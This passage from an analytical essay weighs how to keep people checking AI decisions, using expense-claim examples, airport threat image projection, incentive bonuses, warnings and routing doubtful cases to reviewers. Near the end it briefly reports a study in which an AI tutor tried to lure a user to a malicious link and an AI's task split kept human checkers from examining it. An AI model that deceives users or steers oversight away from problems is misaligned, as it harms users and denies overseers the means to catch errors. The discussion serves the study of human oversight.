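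Agarwal and colleagues project this pattern for a newer model. People would decide much more accurately with it but do worse than it would alone. To find a true reversal, where people decide better with a weaker AI than with a stronger one, researchers have to give the two AIs to comparable groups for the same task and compare the final decisions. The recruiting experiment did this, and its one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance.

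### When a weaker AI could be the better choice

A less accurate AI most plausibly leads to better joint results when the two AIs are close in accuracy and the person is much more accurate than either when she checks a case herself. She must also routinely check cases with the weaker AI and stop checking with the better one. This is more likely if the AI gives verdicts without indicating how uncertain they are, if checking is tedious, and if someone else bears the consequences of her mistakes. An expense clerk who can settle any claim by reading the receipt, but would rather not, fits this description better than a recruiter guessing at mathematical ability from a CV.

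There is no case for a weaker AI if people are bad at finding errors even when they try, as they were with Recchia and colleagues' questions on law and medicine. There is also no case for one if the better AI alone is more accurate than people using the weaker one, and the organisation is free to let the better AI decide. In the recruiting experiment, the better AI alone would have been much more accurate, so it would have made little sense for that employer to weaken it.

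Organisations can't always remove the person. Laws may forbid fully automated decisions, and the person may know things about a case that the AI doesn't. If she has to stay, the choice is which AI she works with, and she could again get better results with the less accurate one.

The case for a weaker AI is strongest when some errors are rare but very costly, because they barely affect joint accuracy. Suppose that in a thousand claims, each of two AIs wrongly approves one ruinous fraud. The 75% accurate AI also makes 249 ordinary errors, and the 95% accurate AI makes 49. As in the opening example, the clerk catches 80% of all errors with the first AI and 20% with the second. Wrongful overrides cost nothing because a colleague reverses them.

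| | 75% AI | 95% AI, with the clerk | 95% AI, without the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors missed per 1,000 claims | 49.8 | 39.2 | 49 |
| Ruinous errors missed per 1,000 claims | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The more accurate AI prevents about 11 more ordinary errors but lets through 0.6 more ruinous ones. If a ruinous error costs more than about 18 ordinary ones, the company does better with the less accurate AI. Removing the clerk would only let more frauds through.

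The comparison changes if the better AI also makes fewer ruinous errors. If the 75% AI wrongly approved five such frauds for every one that the 95% AI approved, in line with their overall error rates, the clerk would miss one with the weaker AI and 0.8 with the better one. The better AI would then be better on both counts. So the argument holds only if the upgrade removes the ordinary errors and leaves the ruinous ones. That could happen, since ruinous errors may involve unusual cases that neither AI has learned to handle. But a company that deliberately weakened its AI would have to make sure that the extra errors were all ordinary, and it could seldom be certain of that.

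## What keeps people checking without making the AI worse?

Several measures make people check more or catch more errors without making the AI worse. Which one is likely to help depends on why people have stopped checking. Errors may have become rare, checking may not be worth the effort, accepting the AI's answer may have become a habit, or people may not realise that the AI can be wrong. Researchers have tested most of these measures only in short experiments, where the gains in final accuracy were often small. The only one with a long record of use is showing fake threats to airport screeners, which airports have done for more than twenty years.

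### Planting errors for people to find

At many airports, the X-ray machine sometimes adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The system then tells the screener whether she caught the fake threat or missed it. Screeners therefore see threats more often and learn how well they are doing, which is hard to learn from real threats because they are so rare.

The American aviation authority was about to introduce the system when Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent. Britain requires it for cabin baggage, and QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the company has supported the British scheme for over 20 years. Many airports also use the results to judge their staff. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many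 fake threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

Screeners at one airport caught 88% of the fake threats added to their images. That doesn't show how many real threats they would catch, or how many they would catch if no fakes were used. Some fakes are easy to recognise as fakes. In a test of 600 of the images, 51 screeners found that about a third had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the fakes added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those added to bags. If screeners learn to look for signs of a fake, the 88% overstates how well they find real threats.

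Fake threats also don't stop attention from declining over a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss airport security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload caught 2% fewer fake threats after ten minutes and then got worse at an increasing rate. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes.

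Laboratory experiments give better evidence that planting targets helps. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 images with feedback helped them find more of the Ts in the original 250, and false alarms stayed rare. The extra images worked about equally well in one block or scattered among the others. Many earlier attempts to reduce the prevalence effect had failed, including making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at.

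Later experiments in the same study suggest that planting targets works by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't produce the benefit. But when people had to look for both Ts and Os, planting helped most with the letter the researchers planted more often. A company would therefore need to plant errors that resemble the AI's real ones. It can do this for errors it already knows about, such as misread currencies, but not for a kind of error nobody has noticed yet.

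### A field experiment on rare cells

Epping and colleagues tested a related idea on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Their 290 participants looked for cancerous blood cells without AI help. Two thirds of the images were ordinary work, on which participants got no feedback, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The other third were test images, on which participants got feedback and competed for the prizes. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the test images for some participants and in 50% for others. For the second group, this raised the share of cancerous images overall to about 30%.

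When 20% of the test images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in their ordinary work and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. When 50% did, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms, as people do when they apply a less strict standard for calling a cell cancerous, so the two error rates were much closer.

The researchers also asked some participants whether the cell was cancerous and others for the probability that it was. The combined yes-or-no answers of nine people who had received the 20% feedback missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Averaging probabilities missed far fewer, because an answer of "40%" gives more information than "no".

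They then corrected the probabilities, using the test images to find out how far people's estimates were off. If *p* is the original probability and *q* the corrected one, the formula is

ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = *α* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *β*

Here *α* makes estimates more or less extreme, and *β* moves them all up or down. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 1.1, for example, the formula triples the odds. An estimate of 30% becomes 56%, so the image's rating changes from "probably healthy" to "probably cancerous".

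Correcting each person's estimates separately backfired in the 20% condition, where individuals then missed about 58% of the cancerous cells. But when Epping and colleagues also corrected the group averages, the groups missed only about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. Before that correction, the averages had been consistently too low. In one set of labels, the group rated some images between 29% and 43% likely to be cancerous, and about three quarters of those images were cancerous.

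An employer could similarly ask clerks how likely each of the AI's marks is to be wrong, then correct their estimates using claims with known answers. But the 9% miss rate required nine people per image, and few companies would pay nine clerks to check the same taxi receipt. The experiment also doesn't show how people would respond to the same feedback while seeing an AI's recommendation.

### Paying people to think for themselves

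Even someone who knows exactly how accurate the AI is may have good reason to accept an answer she could improve on. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a model much like the ones in which workers decide whether to investigate a case. A person gains *r* for a right decision and loses *l* for a wrong one. She can accept the AI's answer, which is right with probability *a*, or solve the case herself, which costs effort *C* and gives the right answer with probability *h*. Comparing her expected payoffs shows that she should accept the AI's answer whenever

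*a* ≥ *h* − *C*/(*r* + *l*)

Suppose the expense clerk is right 85% of the time when she works out a claim herself, but the effort is worth 0.2 to her. She gains 1 for a right decision and loses 1 for a wrong one. She then accepts any mark that is at least 75% likely to be right, although she would be more accurate if she worked out the claims whose marks are between 75% and 85% likely to be right.

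The proposed remedy is a bonus *b* for each case she solves herself and gets right. The condition becomes *a* ≥ *h* + (*bh* − *C*)/(*r* + *l*), so a bonus of *C*/*h* cancels the effect of effort and leaves *a* ≥ *h*. For the clerk, that is 0.2/0.85, or about 0.24. A larger bonus would make her solve claims she should leave to the AI.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. Everyone saw the AI's answer and confidence. One group earned 6p for each right answer. The second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves. The third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving a picture themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

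| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer directly | Right answers | Right answers where people usually beat the AI | Pictures completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every picture | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people rely on the AI less. But with the bonus on every picture, many people chose to solve a picture and then gave the AI's answer anyway. The rate was 45%, compared with 17% without a bonus and 32% with the targeted bonus. Some may have agreed with the AI after thinking about it, but several said they did it for the money.

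The evidence that the targeted bonus improved decisions is weaker than it looks. The paper reports the one-point gain as highly significant, but the gain is 0.09 standard deviations. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people, chance would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. The larger gain, from 49.9% to 57.3% on the pictures where people usually beat the AI, would not be significant in such a comparison either.

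The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental effort. Multiplying the number of pictures they completed by their accuracy gives about 15.4 right answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. A hospital that could give people more time might accept that tradeoff, but an employer with a fixed number of hours might not.

### Interrupting the habit of accepting

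People may also keep accepting the AI's answers out of habit. One remedy is to have them do the task themselves from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation in which people monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Halfway through three half-hour sessions, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes. Afterwards, they noticed more of the automation's failures than participants whose engine task stayed automated.

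Handing work back does little harm if people can do it well. The expense clerk could judge one batch of claims each week without seeing any marks, and the company could compare her decisions with the AI's. This would also give her the practice that people may lose when an AI does the work. But the 1996 experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts, or how often a company would have to repeat the exercise after months of nearly perfect automation.

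Training can also show people the machine's failures before they start work. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some had seen the aid fail during training, while others had only heard that it might. Those who had seen failures checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Staging a few failures takes little extra training, but the effect may fade the longer people go without seeing another.

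A more demanding approach is to make people answer before they see what the AI says. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and several other designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Together, the designs reduced people's tendency to follow wrong advice more than adding explanations did. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

Answering first can also show people which of the AI's answers to check. Suppose the clerk is right on 85% of claims, the AI is right on 95%, and their errors are unrelated. In a thousand claims, they will disagree on 185. The AI will be wrong on about 42 of these, or 23%, compared with 5% of all claims, so she can concentrate on checking the disagreements.

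A clerk who answers first still has to decide who is right when she and the AI disagree, and the AI will usually be right. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people answered first but still missed most of the AI's errors. The clerk also has to work through every claim, so the company loses much of the time it hoped to save.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Warning people that the AI can be wrong takes almost no effort, but it helps only if they don't already know this or tend to forget it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments. People judged whether made-up tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells. The AI was right on 50 of 60 samples. The ten it got wrong all had the same 60/40 mix of colours, so people could see the errors for themselves.

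In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of these ten samples, compared with 20% for people who read that 80% were correct and 29% for people who read neither. In the second half of the task, people who read the "20% wrong" wording did significantly better than those who read neither, but the difference between the two wordings could have been due to chance.

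In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment repeated this test and added a group that worked without the AI.

| | Errors on samples the AI got wrong | Errors on such samples after the AI was switched off | Errors on all 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% | 3.8 |
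| AI, without a warning | 35% | 24% | 3.9 |
| No AI | 4% | 6% | 1.9 |

The last column combines the error rates for each kind of sample. This time, the warning made no significant difference while people had the AI. Warned or not, they made about twice as many errors as people without it. The AI helped with another kind of sample that people found harder, but not enough to make up for the errors it caused.

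The warning may have protected people somewhat after the AI was gone. Unwarned people still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, but warned people did not. However, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant.

Ignorance of the AI's error rate can't explain most of this. In the third experiment, over 80% of the unwarned people who had used the AI said they had noticed errors. On average, those people put its error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%, but they still followed it on many samples where they could have seen the error. Telling such people that the AI makes mistakes is unlikely to change much, but warning them about the particular samples it gets wrong might.

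### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If an AI can identify which of its answers are doubtful, people can check only those. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this division of work, which also makes errors more common among the answers people check.

Suppose the expense AI is right on 95% of claims. Out of every thousand claims, the company sends the clerk only the 100 with the lowest AI confidence scores, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The AI is now wrong on 30% of the claims she checks, instead of 5%. If she catches 80% of those errors, 26 remain: the six she misses and the 20 in claims that nobody checks. If she had reviewed all thousand claims and caught 20% of the errors, 40 would have remained. But even if she caught every error in the claims she was sent, the other 20 would remain.

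In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that people's answers added little when the AI was much more accurate than they were. They gave questions on reading, facts, science, logic and deception to GPT-5-mini and to 420 members of the public. Excluding one set of questions that was too easy for the AI, the AI was right on 68.9% and the majority answers of small groups were right on 49.9%. Using people's answers when the AI's confidence was low raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a difference the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

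Xu and colleagues then tried to help people with the questions the AI was least sure about by showing them its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions the researchers analysed, so people had many errors to find.

| | Right without help | Right after seeing the AI's two answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
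| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 9.9 points |

The gain where the AI was wrong was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people relied too much on the AI's suggestions, and people did adopt a suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong. But some difference between the gains where the AI was right and where it was wrong was almost unavoidable, because the correct answer was usually on the screen when the AI was right but could appear only as the second choice, if at all, when it was wrong. People's accuracy also didn't fall on the questions the AI got wrong. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the difference between the two gains falls just short of statistical significance.

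A more serious problem appeared in the tests of deception, where people and the AI had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation or while doing a task. GPT-5-mini was more confident about a randomly chosen right judgement than a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time. Sending people its least confident cases would therefore have found errors no better than sending them random cases.

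Another method broke each question into parts and asked people for help with the parts the AI was unsure about. This seemed to help with some questions that required looking up several facts. But in one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People got every deception case wrong with this method, so an AI that chooses what people check can keep them from looking at the real problem.

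A company that sends people only the doubtful cases should therefore also have them check a random sample of the cases the AI is confident about. In the expense example, a hundred of the 900 such claims would contain only about two errors, so the clerk would again be looking for something rare. Planting errors among those hundred could help keep her alert.

### Would a worse AI do any of this better?

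Planting errors is the closest alternative to deliberately lowering the AI's accuracy, because both give people more errors to find. But the company knows which errors it planted, so it can undo any that people miss.

The earlier model of the clerk's threshold, in which both kinds of mistake are equally bad, shows how much this matters. In the second row of the table, the company adds 100 claims whose marks it knows are wrong to the usual thousand, so 10% of the marks she sees are wrong. The table counts only the real claims.

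| Per 1,000 real claims | AI errors missed | Right marks reversed | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% AI | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 99% AI with 100 planted errors | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| 90% AI | 54 | 16 | 70 |

She catches 46% of errors both with planted errors and with the worse AI, but she misses only five real errors when some are planted, compared with 54 with the worse AI.

Planting gives the clerk 100 extra claims to read and leads her to reverse more correct marks. In this example, it is worth doing only if a missed error does about five times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, even before counting her time. Planting might cause fewer wrongful reversals in practice. The students who searched for letters found more targets without raising more false alarms, although Epping and colleagues' participants did raise more.

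A company that deliberately weakens a good AI usually still has the better AI's answers, so it could use them to correct any marks it made wrong on purpose. This would amount to planting errors. So even if people need more errors to stay alert, there is little reason to let the extra ones affect real decisions. The other measures don't add errors, but people may still make worse decisions if the company rewards them for overruling an AI that is usually right.

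Airports have used planted threats for far longer than any of these experiments lasted, but they can't easily show that the practice helps screeners find real bombs, because real bombs are too rare to measure the effect. A company that processes expense claims could test it more easily. It could plant errors for half of its clerks, have experienced reviewers recheck a random sample of both groups' real claims, and compare how many of the AI's errors each group missed after a month and after a year.
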